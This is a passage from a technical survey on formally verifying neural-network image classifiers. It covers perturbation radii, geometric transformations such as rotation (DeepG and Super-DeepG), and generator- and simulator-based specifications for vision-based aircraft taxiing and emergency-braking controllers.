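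If the radius is so large that the region includes images with a different meaning, a correct proof of robustness also proves that the network is wrong on some inputs. For example, suppose x₀ shows a 3 and a verifier has proved that the network answers "3" for every input within 0.4 of x₀. If some x₁ in that region shows a 5, the same proof establishes that the network is wrong about x₁.

The usual radius for digits, 0.3, seems too large. In a sample of 100 digits, people relabelled 21 after some change within this radius. If that rate holds for all digits, a network that always agreed with people could have a certified accuracy of at most about 79%. The best result in the comparison by Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos was 94%, so at least 15% of digits would have both a proof and an image within the radius for which the proof guarantees the wrong answer. These figures are rough because the sample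 is small, but a larger sample is very unlikely to close the whole gap between 79% and 94%.

Accuracy on the test pictures doesn't reveal the problem, because they are as tidy as the training pictures. MNIST digits are centred, straightened and almost purely black and white, so pictures halfway between a 3 and a 5 hardly occur. A network can therefore rely on clues that have little to do with a digit's shape. Tramèr and colleagues mention the number of bright pixels, which predicts an 8 fairly well in this collection and remains a usable clue when pixels change by 0.4. Among the digits that people labelled differently after changes of 0.4, an ordinary network agreed with the new label on 51%, while five networks built to resist small changes agreed on between 8% and 27%.

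### Choosing a radius

For each image x, there is a smallest change that gives it a new meaning. Tramèr and colleagues write the size of this change as ε\*(x). A specification with ε above ε\*(x) requires a wrong answer for some changed version of x. One with ε below ε\*(x) avoids this but leaves out larger harmless changes, such as the one-pixel shift. No ε avoids both problems, and ε\*(x) differs from image to image.

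A better measure of distance might help, ideally one that always puts two pictures of the same class closer together than two pictures of different classes. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing this ideal measure is as hard as perfect classification, because a program that had it could store one labelled picture from each class and correctly label any new picture by finding the nearest stored one. The circularity argument about pedestrians therefore applies to distances too.

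In photographs, too, two changes of the same L2 size can differ in whether they alter the meaning. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, an L2 change of 19. Random noise of the same L2 size left the picture looking the same. Small objects are a particular concern for L2 proofs. Suppose a distant pedestrian covers 3 by 8 pixels and differs from the road behind by 0.1 in each of the three colours. Painting the pedestrian out changes 72 coordinates by 0.1, which is an L2 distance of about 0.85. Researchers have certified ImageNet networks at an L2 radius of 1. A proof at that radius around this photograph would require the network to give the same answer with and without the pedestrian.

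The usual L∞ radii for photographs probably carry less risk of changing an image's meaning. Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier findings that, on CIFAR-10, changes of 25/255 can reliably mislead human labellers and changes of 32/255 can turn one class into another. The usual test radii, 2/255 and 8/255, are well below both, but a proof at 2/255 covers little more than faint noise.

Developers could set the radius by asking people, much as Hu and colleagues did for frost and blur, but it is hard to find the altered pictures whose meaning has changed. At a radius of 0.4, people gave a different label to 37% of the digits that a program had altered and 88% of those that a person had altered. If a program finds no change of meaning within some radius, its search may have missed one.

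### Attackers who knock over stop signs

Gilmer and colleagues object that few real attackers have any reason to stay within even a well-chosen radius. They found that well over fifty papers on defending classifiers used much the same rules, under which the attacker receives a randomly chosen input and may change it by at most ε. They looked for a real product or system whose attackers would have to keep their changes invisible, and found no convincing case. For example, someone who illegally streams a boxing match can crop the video or film it off a television screen, because the viewers will put up with that. An attacker who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it over.

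An attacker may not need to change any pixels. Gilmer and colleagues describe a *test set attack*, in which the attacker submits ordinary pictures and hopes the network gets one wrong. Training for robustness often makes this attack easier, because it lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures. The CIFAR-10 network with the best certified accuracy at 2/255 misclassifies one unaltered picture in five, so the attacker would need about five tries on average.

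Defenders of the small radius can reply that robustness to tiny changes is necessary for robustness to larger ones that preserve a picture's content. An attacker who may make any content-preserving change may also make changes too small to see, so a network that fails under tiny changes also fails under the wider rules. Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's five authors, adds in a section of his own that such errors can matter for security even if they are rare, since an attacker may find them easily, repeat them and use them against many networks.

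Robustness to small changes in pixel values is necessary, but far from sufficient, for robustness to all changes that preserve an image's meaning. In *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, Balunović, Baader and colleagues (2019) tested digit classifiers on 100 random shifts of each digit, of up to two pixels in each direction. An ordinary network misclassified at least one shifted version of 52% of the digits. Training against small changes in each pixel's brightness (L∞ changes) reduced this only to 45.5%, while training on shifted digits reduced it to 4%.

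Small radii also provide a measurable test, because each image within ε takes its label from the photograph at the centre, so a program can test a network on images that nobody has looked at. Gilmer and colleagues say that the researchers who introduced the test in this form meant it as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate. Evaluation by attack turned out to be unreliable, and later attacks showed that 18 published defences were weaker than reported. A sound proof avoids this problem because no later attack can succeed inside the proved region. This is a good argument for proofs, but not for using pixel distance rather than something else to define the region.

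### Changes with names

Alternatively, a specification can name a change that occurs in real camera images and let its size vary. The table gives five such changes, where p is the value of a pixel in the original picture.

| Change | Parameter | How a program calculates the new picture |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | angle θ | it fills each pixel from the point that lies θ back around the centre |
| Scaling | factor λ | it fills each pixel from the point 1/λ times as far from the centre |
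| Brightness | β | it replaces p with p + β |
| Contrast | α | it replaces p with α·p |
| Blur | t, from 0 to 1 | it replaces p with (1 − t)·p + t·(the average of the surrounding pixels) |

A change in brightness and contrast is usually written as α·p + β, where p is the pixel's original value. Since p is known, the new value is linear in α and β. A verifier can treat α and β as the inputs and add a linear layer in front of the network to compute the picture from them. ReLUs can keep the pixel values between 0 and 1. The blur in the table can be handled the same way, but a blur whose parameter is the *width* of the averaged area would generally not be linear in that parameter.

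Rotation is harder. The property for up to 10 degrees either way is

for all θ with −10° ≤ θ ≤ 10°: class(N(R_θ(x₀))) = y₀

where R_θ(x₀) is the original picture after rotation by θ, and y₀ is its label. If (i, j) is the position of a pixel relative to the centre, its new value is

I(i·cos θ + j·sin θ, −i·sin θ + j·cos θ)

This point usually falls between pixels of the original, so the function I takes a weighted average of the four nearest ones.

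Rotating a CIFAR-10 picture by 10 degrees moves a pixel at its edge by almost three positions, so the rotated picture is usually far outside the radii in the previous section. Yet the permitted pictures form only a curve through the space of all pictures, with one picture for each angle.

### Bounding the pixels of a rotated picture

Testing every tenth of a degree would leave infinitely many angles untested. DeepG, Balunović and colleagues' tool, covers all the angles by bounding each pixel's value above and below with straight lines in the angle θ. A verifier can use these lines as it uses the linear bounds on a ReLU. Earlier tools lost precision at every step because they bounded the sines, cosines and products one at a time, whereas DeepG treats the whole calculation from angle to pixel value as a single function.

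Balunović and colleagues work through one pixel of an MNIST digit, for angles from 0 to π/4 (45 degrees). First, DeepG samples some angles and calculates the pixel's value at each:

| Angle in radians | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel value | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.44 |

It then looks for the line that stays below all the samples and is as close to them as possible on average. Here the line is 1.07 − 0.90·θ.

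This line is not yet a valid lower bound, since it may rise above the true curve between the samples. At θ = 0 it certainly does, because it gives 1.07 and no pixel can exceed 1. The second step is to limit how far the line can rise above the curve. Let f(θ) be the height of the line minus the true value, and suppose that f changes by at most L per radian. On any piece of the range with midpoint m and width w,

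f(θ) ≤ f(m) + L·w/2

DeepG keeps splitting the piece with the highest limit until the remaining uncertainty is below a chosen tolerance. In the example, the tolerance is 0.02 and the result is 0.08.

Finally, DeepG lowers the line by 0.08 and by a further 0.02 for the tolerance, which gives 0.97 − 0.90·θ. This line is a lower bound on the pixel's value at every angle in the range. At 0.1 radians, the bound is 0.88. A single interval for the whole range could give a lower bound of at most 0.44, because the pixel's value falls to 0.44 at 0.7 radians. DeepG finds the upper line in the same way.

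Like the pixel ranges in the MetaRoom benchmark, the enclosure still contains pictures that rotation never produces, so a failed proof doesn't show that the network fails on rotated pictures.

### Results from 2019 to 2026

Balunović and colleagues tested DeepG on 100 pictures from the test set for each combination of network and changes. The table gives the share of correctly classified pictures for which they obtained a proof, next to the share for an earlier method based on intervals. Each limit applies in both directions.

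| Pictures | Permitted changes | Intervals | DeepG |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | rotation up to 30° | 7.1% | 87.8% |
| MNIST | shifts up to 2 pixels, horizontally and vertically | 0% | 77.0% |
| MNIST | rotation up to 5°, scaling and contrast up to 5%, brightness up to 0.01 | 0% | 34.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | rotation up to 10° | 28.4% | 87.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | rotation up to 1°, scaling and contrast up to 1%, brightness up to 0.001 | 0% | 54.4% |

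Combinations of changes are much harder to verify than single changes, even when each change is tiny. The networks also had modest accuracy. The one for CIFAR-10 rotations classified 71.2% of unaltered pictures correctly, so the proofs cover about 63% of all pictures.

DeepG was slow, so Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026) rebuilt it for graphics cards in *Certified geometric robustness*. They work at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, and want to verify networks that find the runway as an aircraft comes in to land. Their version, Super-DeepG, finds the first line without an optimisation program. The best line always touches at least one sample, so Super-DeepG calculates the best line through each sample and keeps the best of these. It also replaces the step-by-step search for the largest violation with a fine, regular grid, which a graphics card can process all at once.

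In tests, DeepG and Super-DeepG each proved 98 of 100 digits robust to rotations of up to 30 degrees, but the average time per digit fell from 211 seconds with DeepG to 0.4 with Super-DeepG. On CIFAR-10, each proved 65 of 100 pictures robust to rotations of up to 10 degrees, and the time fell from 40 minutes to under 8 seconds. Part of the speedup comes from hardware, since DeepG ran on an ordinary processor. On Tiny ImageNet, Super-DeepG proved 18 of 100 pictures robust to rotations of up to 5 degrees, using a network not specially trained for rotation.

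Other recent work covers more kinds of changes. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) studies networks that control a system using camera images, and allows several changes to affect several objects in the same image. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) considers homographies, which describe how the image of a flat surface, such as a road sign or a runway, distorts when the camera moves.

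### Cutting one parameter into pieces

A verifier can cover the whole range of a single parameter by splitting it into pieces, as it does with the five inputs of ACAS Xu. Smaller pieces give tighter bounds because a short stretch of a curve is nearly straight. When Cohen and colleagues split the range from −30 to 30 degrees into ten pieces, they verified 86 of 100 digits. With sixty pieces, they verified 98, all the digits that the network classified correctly.

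Instead of using more pieces, *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) tightens the bounds on each pixel by using lines with kinks in them. With ten pieces, this method verified 91 digits to Super-DeepG's 86, but it took 28 seconds per digit instead of about one. Super-DeepG with sixty pieces verified more digits and was still faster. However, more pieces cannot make up for very loose bounds. FGV, a rival tool that bounds each step of the rotation separately, verified at most 23 of 100 CIFAR-10 pictures on a network without special training, even with pieces of two millionths of a degree. Super-DeepG verified 65 with pieces of one degree.

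Cutting the parameter ranges into pieces works only when there are few parameters. If one parameter needs 60 pieces, two need 3,600, and six need about 47 billion. Rotation, scaling, brightness, contrast and shifts in two directions together take six parameters. A homography generally takes eight, so it is already a difficult case. If all 3,072 coordinates of a CIFAR-10 picture vary separately, cutting each range into just two gives 2³⁰⁷² pieces, or about 10⁹²⁵.

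### Chosen photographs and an unfinished list

Named changes still need a limit. A 6 becomes a 9 after half a turn, and a picture with zero contrast shows nothing. But an engineer can judge whether 10 degrees is a reasonable limit for a loose camera, and would struggle to judge an L∞ radius of 8/255. The formula also describes changes to the picture, and only indirectly changes in the world. Rotating a photograph is a good model of a tilted camera but a poor one of a pedestrian who leans forward. Adding the same β to every pixel is at best a rough model of dusk, because headlights stay bright while everything else gets darker.

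A specification that uses a range of angles instead of a radius still starts from a photograph that someone has chosen and labelled. Kaulen and colleagues give the example of a benchmark with 100 such images. A car's camera will take new pictures that are not rotated or brightened copies of any of these, and the proofs do not apply to them.

The list of changes is open-ended too. Separate proofs for rotation and for brightness do not cover a picture that is both rotated and brighter, so each combination needs its own proof. Gilmer and colleagues suggest leaving some kinds of change out of training and testing the network on them. This measures, but does not prove, whether the network's robustness extends to changes that nobody planned for. Many changes also have no formula with one or two parameters. For example, nobody can write down how the pixels move when a pedestrian opens an umbrella,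 although researchers have trained generative models to imitate some changes of this kind.

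## Can a simulator, a generative model or a second network define what an image shows?

A driving simulator draws each picture from a description of the scene, which lists such things as the positions of the pedestrians, the shape of the road and the weather. The description settles whether the picture shows a pedestrian, and nobody has to look at a pixel to find out. Girard-Satabin and colleagues build specifications on this fact. If s is a description, g is the simulator and f is the network, then g(s) is the picture and f(g(s)) is the network's answer. They require

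for all s in S: Φ(s, f(g(s)))

where S contains every description that the simulator accepts, and Φ is a formula that compares the answer with the scene. For a car, the formula might be

s contains a pedestrian in the car's path ⟹ f(g(s)) = "brake"

The precondition constrains only s, whose entries have names and units, so an engineer can write it much like a property of ACAS Xu. The image is then an intermediate value in a larger program whose input is structured.

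Carmakers already test networks in simulators, but testers can easily overlook a dangerous scene. Girard-Satabin and colleagues mention a crash in which the camera failed to distinguish a white lorry from a bright sky. A proof for all s would cover this combination, as long as the simulator has parameters for the colour of the lorry and the brightness of the sky.

### A camera with two pixels

A very small generator shows how such a proof works. Suppose a camera has two pixels, one facing an obstacle and one facing the background. The distance d to the obstacle runs from 0.1 to 0.9, where 1 stands for 50 metres, and the lighting z runs from −0.1 to 0.1. The generator draws a near obstacle brighter than a far one:

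x₁ = 1 − d + z

x₂ = 0.5 + z

A network estimates the distance as f(x) = x₂ − x₁ + 0.5. Substituting the two pixel values gives

f(g(d, z)) = (0.5 + z) − (1 − d + z) + 0.5 = d

The estimate is exactly right at every distance and in every permitted light.

The proof depends on both pixels getting brighter together. For distances between 0.4 and 0.5, x₁ lies between 0.4 and 0.7, and x₂ between 0.4 and 0.6. A verifier given only these two ranges could prove only that the estimate lies between 0.2 and 0.7. Joining the generator to the network excludes combinations of pixel values that the generator never produces.

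### The CAMUS driving task

Girard-Satabin and colleagues suggest splitting a driving network into a perception part p, which recovers the scene from the picture, and a reasoning part r, which decides what to do. They require p to return the description from which the simulator drew the picture, within a tolerance ε:

for all s in S: ‖s − p(g(s))‖ ≤ ε

Engineers can leave out parameters that don't matter for driving, such as decorations. The reasoning part, r, then receives structured inputs. If the car has to follow another country's traffic rules, only r needs a new proof.

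A toy driving task illustrates the framework. Each input is a square black-and-white picture in which every white pixel is an obstacle. A network must output "change direction" if at least one obstacle lies in the lower half of the picture, and "no change" otherwise. The simulator is a short program that places the obstacles. Pictures of 9 by 9 pixels allow 2⁸¹ arrangements, or about 2.4 × 10²⁴, which is too many to test. The abstract announces a formal proof for this network, but the section on experiments defers the results to a later version. The task therefore shows how to write such a specification but gives no evidence that a verifier can prove it.

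This task also avoids the main difficulty, because an obstacle is just a white pixel and Girard-Satabin and colleagues can write the property directly on the pixels. For a realistic simulator, a verifier would need the whole drawing procedure as a formula, and s might contain thousands or millions of variables. Their tool, ONNX2SMT, translates neural networks into logic but could not represent a simulator.

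Seshia and colleagues use the same construction to replace distance in pixels. They call the set of scene descriptions the *semantic feature space* and write R for the procedure that renders a description as a picture. Their version of robustness is

for all s, s′: s ≈ s′ ⟹ f(R(s)) ≈ f(R(s′))

where ≈ means "similar". Two scenes in which a pedestrian stands a few centimetres further left are similar by this standard, even if hundreds of pixels change. An engineer still has to decide how much each parameter may vary, but can do so in metres or degrees. Like local robustness, this property compares the network's answers only with each other, so a network that never reports a pedestrian satisfies it. The CAMUS formula compares the answer with the scene and rules such a network out.

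### A network that draws runways

A generator that is a neural network solves the translation problem because it has the same kinds of layers as the network under test, so a verifier can process the two as one network, as in the competition's cGAN and LinearizeNN benchmarks. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) gives two reasons for doing this with vehicles: there is no established mathematical model of the images a real camera might produce, and many safety requirements concern positions and speeds rather than images.

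Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, applied the idea to an aircraft that steers itself along a runway. (Sydney Katz, the first author, is not the Katz who led the work on Reluplex.) A camera on the wing delivers a picture, which a program reduces to 8 by 16 grey pixels. From this picture, a network estimates the aircraft's sideways distance p from the centre line, in metres, and its heading error θ. A fixed rule then sets the steering angle:

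φ = −0.74·p − 0.44·θ

An aircraft to one side of the line, or pointing away from it, therefore steers back.

They obtained a generator by training a *generative adversarial network* (GAN), which consists of two networks trained with opposing objectives. The generator produces pictures, and the discriminator classifies pictures as generated or taken from the training set. In a *conditional* GAN, the generator also receives a description of what to draw. The training pictures were 10,000 views of a runway from the flight simulator X-Plane 11, each labelled with p and θ.

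The generator takes p, θ and two *latent variables*, numbers that account for differences between pictures taken at the same p and θ. On this runway, the main difference is how much of a centre-line dash is in view. Since most verifiers could not handle the GAN's architecture, Katz, Corso and colleagues trained a simpler ReLU network to reproduce its pictures. They then joined this ReLU network to the network that takes the pictures as input, which gave a single network with four inputs instead of 128.

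### Following the aircraft over time

A single wrong estimate need not take an aircraft off the runway, whereas a series of small errors in the same direction might. Katz, Corso and colleagues therefore verified the *closed loop*, in which each steering command moves the aircraft and so changes the next picture. The aircraft moves according to

new p = p + v·Δt·sin θ

new θ = θ + (v/L)·Δt·tan φ

where v is the speed of 5 metres per second, L is the 5 metres between the front and back wheels, and Δt is the time step. The calculation then proceeds as follows:

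1. Divide the possible states into 128 by 128 cells, each covering a small range of p and a small range of θ.
2. For each cell, use a verifier to find the lowest and highest steering angles that the joined network can produce, over all states in the cell and all permitted latent values.
3. Put these ranges into the equations of motion, and mark every cell that the aircraft could touch after one step.
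4. Repeat from the marked cells.

The method is sound for the joined system because it marks every cell the aircraft can reach, and perhaps some others. If no marked cell lies off the runway, the aircraft can't leave the runway.

The calculation guaranteed that the aircraft stays on the runway from any starting position on it, if its heading error is reasonably small. An aircraft that starts within 10 degrees of straight ahead also reaches a region near the centre line within 16 seconds and remains there. The calculation was inconclusive for aircraft that start near the edge and point outwards, which probably leave the runway.

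Marking whole cells makes the set of possible states grow at every step. In *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) reduced this growth in two ways. First, they kept track of which state leads to which steering angle. Without that link, the calculation must allow for an aircraft at the left edge of a cell steering as if it were at the right edge. Second, they followed the aircraft through two steps before rounding the result to whole cells. The region near the centre line where the aircraft finally stays shrank from 661 cells to 240.

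### Emergency braking

Cai and colleagues also studied a car that must stop before hitting a stationary vehicle. A network estimates the distance from a camera picture, and a controller sets the brakes 20 times a second. A GAN generates a 32 by 32 greyscale picture from the distance and four latent variables. The grid has 100 by 100 cells, covering distances up to 60 metres and speeds up to 30 metres per second.

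Cai and colleagues could not prove a single cell safe when they rounded to whole cells at every step. A car 60 metres from the obstacle, moving at no more than 0.3 metres per second, covers at most 1.5 centimetres in a twentieth of a second, but the cells are 60 centimetres wide. With rounding, the verifier has to mark the neighbouring cell as well, and on the next step that cell's neighbour, until the marked cells reach the obstacle. Rounding after every second step gave 384 safe cells, and after every third step 2,669. With a longer chain, the joined network took too much computation to verify.

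*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) used the same generator to settle every cell of the grid, including the 38% that had remained open.

| Pictures | Generator | Verified by | Proved safe | Collision found | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| grey | GAN | Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 |
| grey | the same GAN | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 |
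| colour | world model | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 |

Their procedure first simulates 5,000 starting points per cell to look for collisions. Where it finds none, it bounds the car's future states, splitting the cell into smaller ones if the bounds are too loose. The largest gain came from also working backwards from collisions to find which states could lead to one, then checking that the car's possible states at some intermediate moment include none of them. This settled 3,774 of the safe cells. The whole grid took 1,043 hours on a powerful graphics card, nearly all of it spent on the cells that Cai and colleagues had left unresolved. Akinwande and colleagues do not claim that their bounds allow for every rounding error.

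Most of the collisions are physically unavoidable. At full braking the car slows by about 7.9 metres per second every second, so from 30 metres per second it needs about 57 metres to stop. In roughly 32% of the grid, the obstacle is closer than the stopping distance, so no controller could prevent a collision. Collisions occurred in simulation in about 35% of the cells, some of which lie only partly in that part of the grid.

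For the colour version, the procedure has so far settled over 80% of the cells, and has not yet analysed 1,822 of the remaining 1,825. This result is for a different system from the one Cai and colleagues released. Akinwande and colleagues replaced the GAN because the verification problem it produced did not fit in the graphics card's memory. They also replaced the attention-based network that reads the distance with a convolutional one, which is easier to bound.

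The second change makes the network easier to verify but less accurate, as certified training does. In a separate test with 10 hours of computing for each network, the researchers proved 120 cells safe with the convolutional network and 10 with an attention network of the released size. The larger attention network misjudged distances by 17 centimetres on average, compared with 38 for the convolutional one.

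### Latent variables with a physical meaning

A guarantee from a generator covers only the permitted range of its latent variables. In the grey braking benchmark, each of the four latent variables ranges from −0.01 to 0.01. Nobody can translate this range into weather, light or types of car. The range may also be extremely narrow. GANs usually draw latent variables from a normal distribution, and if these four follow a standard normal distribution, only about four draws in a billion fall inside the permitted range. The complete result for 10,000 cells may therefore cover hardly more than one picture for each distance.

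Akinwande and colleagues addressed this with a *stochastic world model*, a network that predicts the camera image from the state and from latent variables that stand for physical quantities. For the colour benchmark, the only latent variable is the height of the sun above the horizon, from 0 to 90 degrees. They recorded 240 simulated drives at different sun heights and trained the model to reproduce each image from the recorded distance, speed and sun height. The guarantee is then that the car stops in time from every starting state in a proved cell, with the sun anywhere between the horizon and straight overhead, and an engineer can judge whether that range is wide enough.

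The model separates layout from lighting. The state determines a grid of features, which the network enlarges into a picture. The sun height enters only near the end, where it rescales and shifts whole channels of the picture, so it can make the scene brighter or redder but can't easily move the obstacle. This presumably works better for overall brightness than for shadows, which change shape as the sun moves.

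In the proof, the sun's height can change by any amount between steps, so the car has to stop even if the sun jumps from the horizon to the top of the sky within a twentieth of a second. This makes the property harder to prove than necessary, but a proof still covers every realistic movement of the sun. It doesn't cover rain, fog or snow, because the model has no variable for them.

### Learned changes to a photograph

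A generative model can also alter an existing photograph instead of drawing a scene from scratch. In *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* (2022), the specification starts from a picture x₀ with a label y₀. The model produces a set S(x₀) of altered versions as its latent variables range over a ball, and the requirement is

for all x in S(x₀): class(N(x)) = y₀

This has the form of local robustness, with a learned set of pictures in place of all pictures within ε of x₀. The label still comes from a person who looked at x₀, and the generator only produces the changes. The approach is meant for changes that no formula describes, such as snow settling on a road sign.

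*The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) includes a benchmark of this kind with handwritten digits. Its generator imitates *shear*, which slants a digit like italic type. Another network calculates the average change for the given digit, and the permitted latent values form a ball around that average. Shear, like rotation, has a simple formula, so engineers could have specified this change without a generator. The benchmark is therefore a useful first test, because they can compare the learned changes with exact ones.

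Many generators contain *sigmoid* units, whose graph is a smooth S-shaped curve with no straight pieces. A verifier therefore cannot describe them exactly by splitting them into linear cases, as it can with ReLUs. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, a thesis with a chapter on the same work, handles S-shaped units by counterexample-guided refinement. The verifier encloses the curve between straight lines and looks for a counterexample. If the counterexample does not hold for the real network, the verifier tightens the enclosure around that point and tries again.

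### A second network as the definition

A specification can also take its concepts from a second network h that has learned to recognise them:

for all x: h(x) = "pedestrian" ⟹ N(x) = "pedestrian"

Here x is an ordinary picture, and no generator is involved. The verifier gives both networks the same x and searches for a picture on which h reports a pedestrian and N does not.

Two separately trained networks will almost always disagree on some inputs. Suppose a picture has two pixels with values between 0 and 1. The network h reports a pedestrian if x₁ > 0.6, and N does so if x₁ − 0.1·x₂ > 0.55. On the picture (0.61, 0.7), h reports a pedestrian, but N computes 0.54 and does not. Engineers can avoid these borderline cases by requiring agreement only where h is confident, for example where x₁ ≥ 0.7. Then x₁ − 0.1·x₂ is at least 0.6, which is above N's threshold, so the property holds for every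 picture. With large networks, many disagreements will occur on arrays that look like static, where h's answer is meaningless. Engineers can exclude these arrays by restricting x to inputs close to photographs or to the output of a generator.

If such a proof covered all x, it would apply directly to pictures from a real camera, unlike the generator-based proofs. Suppose tests show that h recognises 99% of the pedestrians in a car's camera pictures. A proof that N reports a pedestrian whenever h does would mean that N recognises at least the same ones. This could be useful if h is too slow to run in a car. But N could still miss the pedestrians that h misses, and a larger h makes the proof harder to find.

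Training a separate h for every concept takes many labelled pictures. A *vision-language model* can supply many concepts at once. Such a model has learned from pictures with captions to turn a picture and a piece of text into two lists of numbers, which are similar if the text fits the picture. An engineer could then write a requirement such as

N(x) = "lorry" ⟹ sim(x, "wheels") > sim(x, "fur")

where sim measures the similarity of the two lists. The formula connects the network's answer with features that a person would expect to see, although nobody has defined wheels in pixels. But the score reflects how people write captions. A picture of an empty road might score highly for "wheels" simply because captions often mention roads and wheels together. The vision-language model therefore has to pass tests on the concepts in question before anyone relies on the formula.

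### Activation patterns

Engineers can also derive a precondition from the network under test. Each input activates some ReLU units and leaves the others inactive. Engineers can record which units are active on nearly all training pictures of a class and which are inactive on nearly all of them. This list is the class's *activation pattern*, and the specification requires the network to assign the class's label to every input that produces the pattern.

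The resulting set of pictures can extend much further than a ball around one photograph. Take a two-pixel classifier whose margin, for changes δ₁ and δ₂ from a central picture, is

m = 0.2 − ReLU(δ₁ + δ₂)

If each pixel may change by up to ε, the margin can fall to 0.2 − 2ε, so local robustness holds only for ε below 0.1. Suppose the unit is inactive on the training pictures of this class. Whenever the unit is inactive, the margin is 0.2, however far the picture is from the centre. For example, the unit is inactive when δ₁ = −0.5 and δ₂ = 0.3, and that picture is five times as far from the centre as the 0.1 limit.

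The pattern is easy for a verifier to use because it fixes the sign of every unit on the list, so the verifier doesn't need to split those units. Its weakness is that the network under test defines the concept. If a network has learned to recognise lorries by the grey road beneath them, its pattern for "lorry" will reflect the road. A proof would then show that the network consistently labels pictures that produce the pattern, whether or not they contain a lorry. Engineers can measure how often new pictures with and without lorries produce the pattern, but these measurements are statistics about test pictures, like the accuracy of h in the previous example.

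### How closely the generated pictures match

For the generator-based proofs, a corresponding test compares generated pictures with the pictures they are supposed to imitate. Katz, Corso and colleagues measured *recall*, the share of training pictures that the generator can reproduce closely enough. For a training picture o taken in state s, they used a verifier to calculate

min over z: ‖o − G(z, s)‖₂

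where G is the generator and z stands for its latent variables. This is the Euclidean distance from o to the closest picture that G can draw for that state. Recall at a given limit is the share of training pictures whose distance stays within the limit.

The measure showed that one candidate generator drew only views between the dashes of the centre line, so a proof based on it would have covered no view of a dash. In this failure, called *mode collapse*, a generator learns to produce only a few kinds of picture that the discriminator classifies as real. The final generator's worst match showed the edge line at a slightly wrong angle.

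Recall falls when the generator misses realistic pictures, but not when it produces unrealistic ones, and these can make a proof fail even if the network handles every realistic picture correctly. Katz, Corso and colleagues found strange marks in pictures generated from extreme latent values, so they reduced the range of both latent variables from ±1 to ±0.8. This removed 36% of the latent combinations without lowering recall much.

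Their measure also compares the generator only with collected pictures, so a generator can score perfectly without ever producing conditions missing from those pictures, such as a wet runway. All 10,000 views came from one 200-metre stretch of runway, and Katz, Corso and colleagues leave other weather and times of day for future work.

Akinwande and colleagues compared several generators on pictures they had not used to train their own models. The average pixel error in the table is a root mean square on a scale from 0 to 1. Structural similarity is 1 for identical pictures and lower when shapes differ.

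| Task | Generator | Weights | Average pixel error | Structural similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing | simplified GAN | 232,000 | 0.041 | 0.849 |
| Taxiing | world model | 231,000 | 0.032 | 0.904 |
| Braking, grey | GAN | 430,000 | 0.186 | 0.449 |
| Braking, grey | world model | 30,000 | 0.167 | 0.713 |
| Braking, colour | GAN | 3,860,000 | 0.191 | 0.489 |
| Braking, colour | world model | 29,000 | 0.118 | 0.823 |

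The benchmark with no unresolved cells uses the grey GAN, which has the lowest structural similarity in the table. Akinwande and colleagues found that this GAN reproduces the scene's average brightness but not its structure. The braking comparison may overstate how well the world models do, because they were trained on the same collection of simulated drives that the test pictures came from, while nobody has published the GANs' training pictures.

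Even the best generator for the driving scene has an average error of 0.118, or about 30 of the 256 brightness levels.

### From generated pictures to a real camera

Critics can object that generator-based verification only moves the missing definition into the generator. Nobody could write a formula for "a car 5 metres ahead", so the generator's weights define it instead, and nobody has verified those weights. If the distance is set to 5 metres but the generator draws a car that looks 8 metres away, a network that correctly estimates 8 metres fails the specification, while one that estimates 5 passes.

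The competition's cGAN benchmark addresses part of this problem. As Kaulen and colleagues describe it, a second network estimates the distance shown in the generated picture, and the verifier checks that this estimate stays close to the requested distance. But the second network is the GAN's discriminator, which was trained against the generator on the same pictures. If both networks are wrong in the same way about what 5 metres looks like, the check still succeeds.

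The researchers who use generators largely accept the objection. Cai and colleagues write that "safety of the cGAN does not guarantee safety in the real world", and defend the method as an addition to simulations and tests. Akinwande and colleagues say that no formal guarantee connects their model to the camera it replaces. Girard-Satabin and colleagues ask that simulated pictures look real and cover sufficiently varied situations, but they don't think anyone can turn this requirement into a formal condition.

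The use of generators can be defended on the grounds that every proof about a vehicle depends on some model of the world, and the equations for how the aircraft moves are also approximations. But an engineer can check those equations by measuring the wheelbase and the speed, and there is no comparable way to check a generator's 232,000 weights one by one. Engineers have to test the whole generator instead, and so far these tests have not involved a real camera. The runway pictures came from X-Plane, and the pictures for the comparison of braking generators came from CARLA, a driving simulator. Akinwande and colleagues name training on real camera data as a next step.

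A stricter specification could allow for the generator's errors. It would require the right answer for every picture within some distance r of a generated one:

for all s, z and x: ‖x − g(s, z)‖ ≤ r ⟹ f(x) fits s

Katz, Corso and colleagues suggest combining generated variation with pixel noise in future work. This is easy for the two-pixel camera. If each pixel may differ from its generated value by up to r, the estimate x₂ − x₁ + 0.5 is wrong by at most 2r, which is 0.1, or 5 metres, when r = 0.05. The guarantee would then cover any real picture in which every pixel is within r of the picture the generator produces for the same scene.

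The difficulty is that r may have to be large. If a shadow falls on the obstacle and lowers x₁ by 0.3 without changing x₂, the network places the obstacle 15 metres too far away. To include this picture, r would have to be 0.3, and the guaranteed bound on the error would grow to 30 metres. The colour braking model also needs a large r. Its average pixel error is 0.118, so r would have to be at least that large to cover all the test pictures, even though they come from a simulator. That is nearly four times 8/255, a radius at which local robustness is already hard to prove for photographs.

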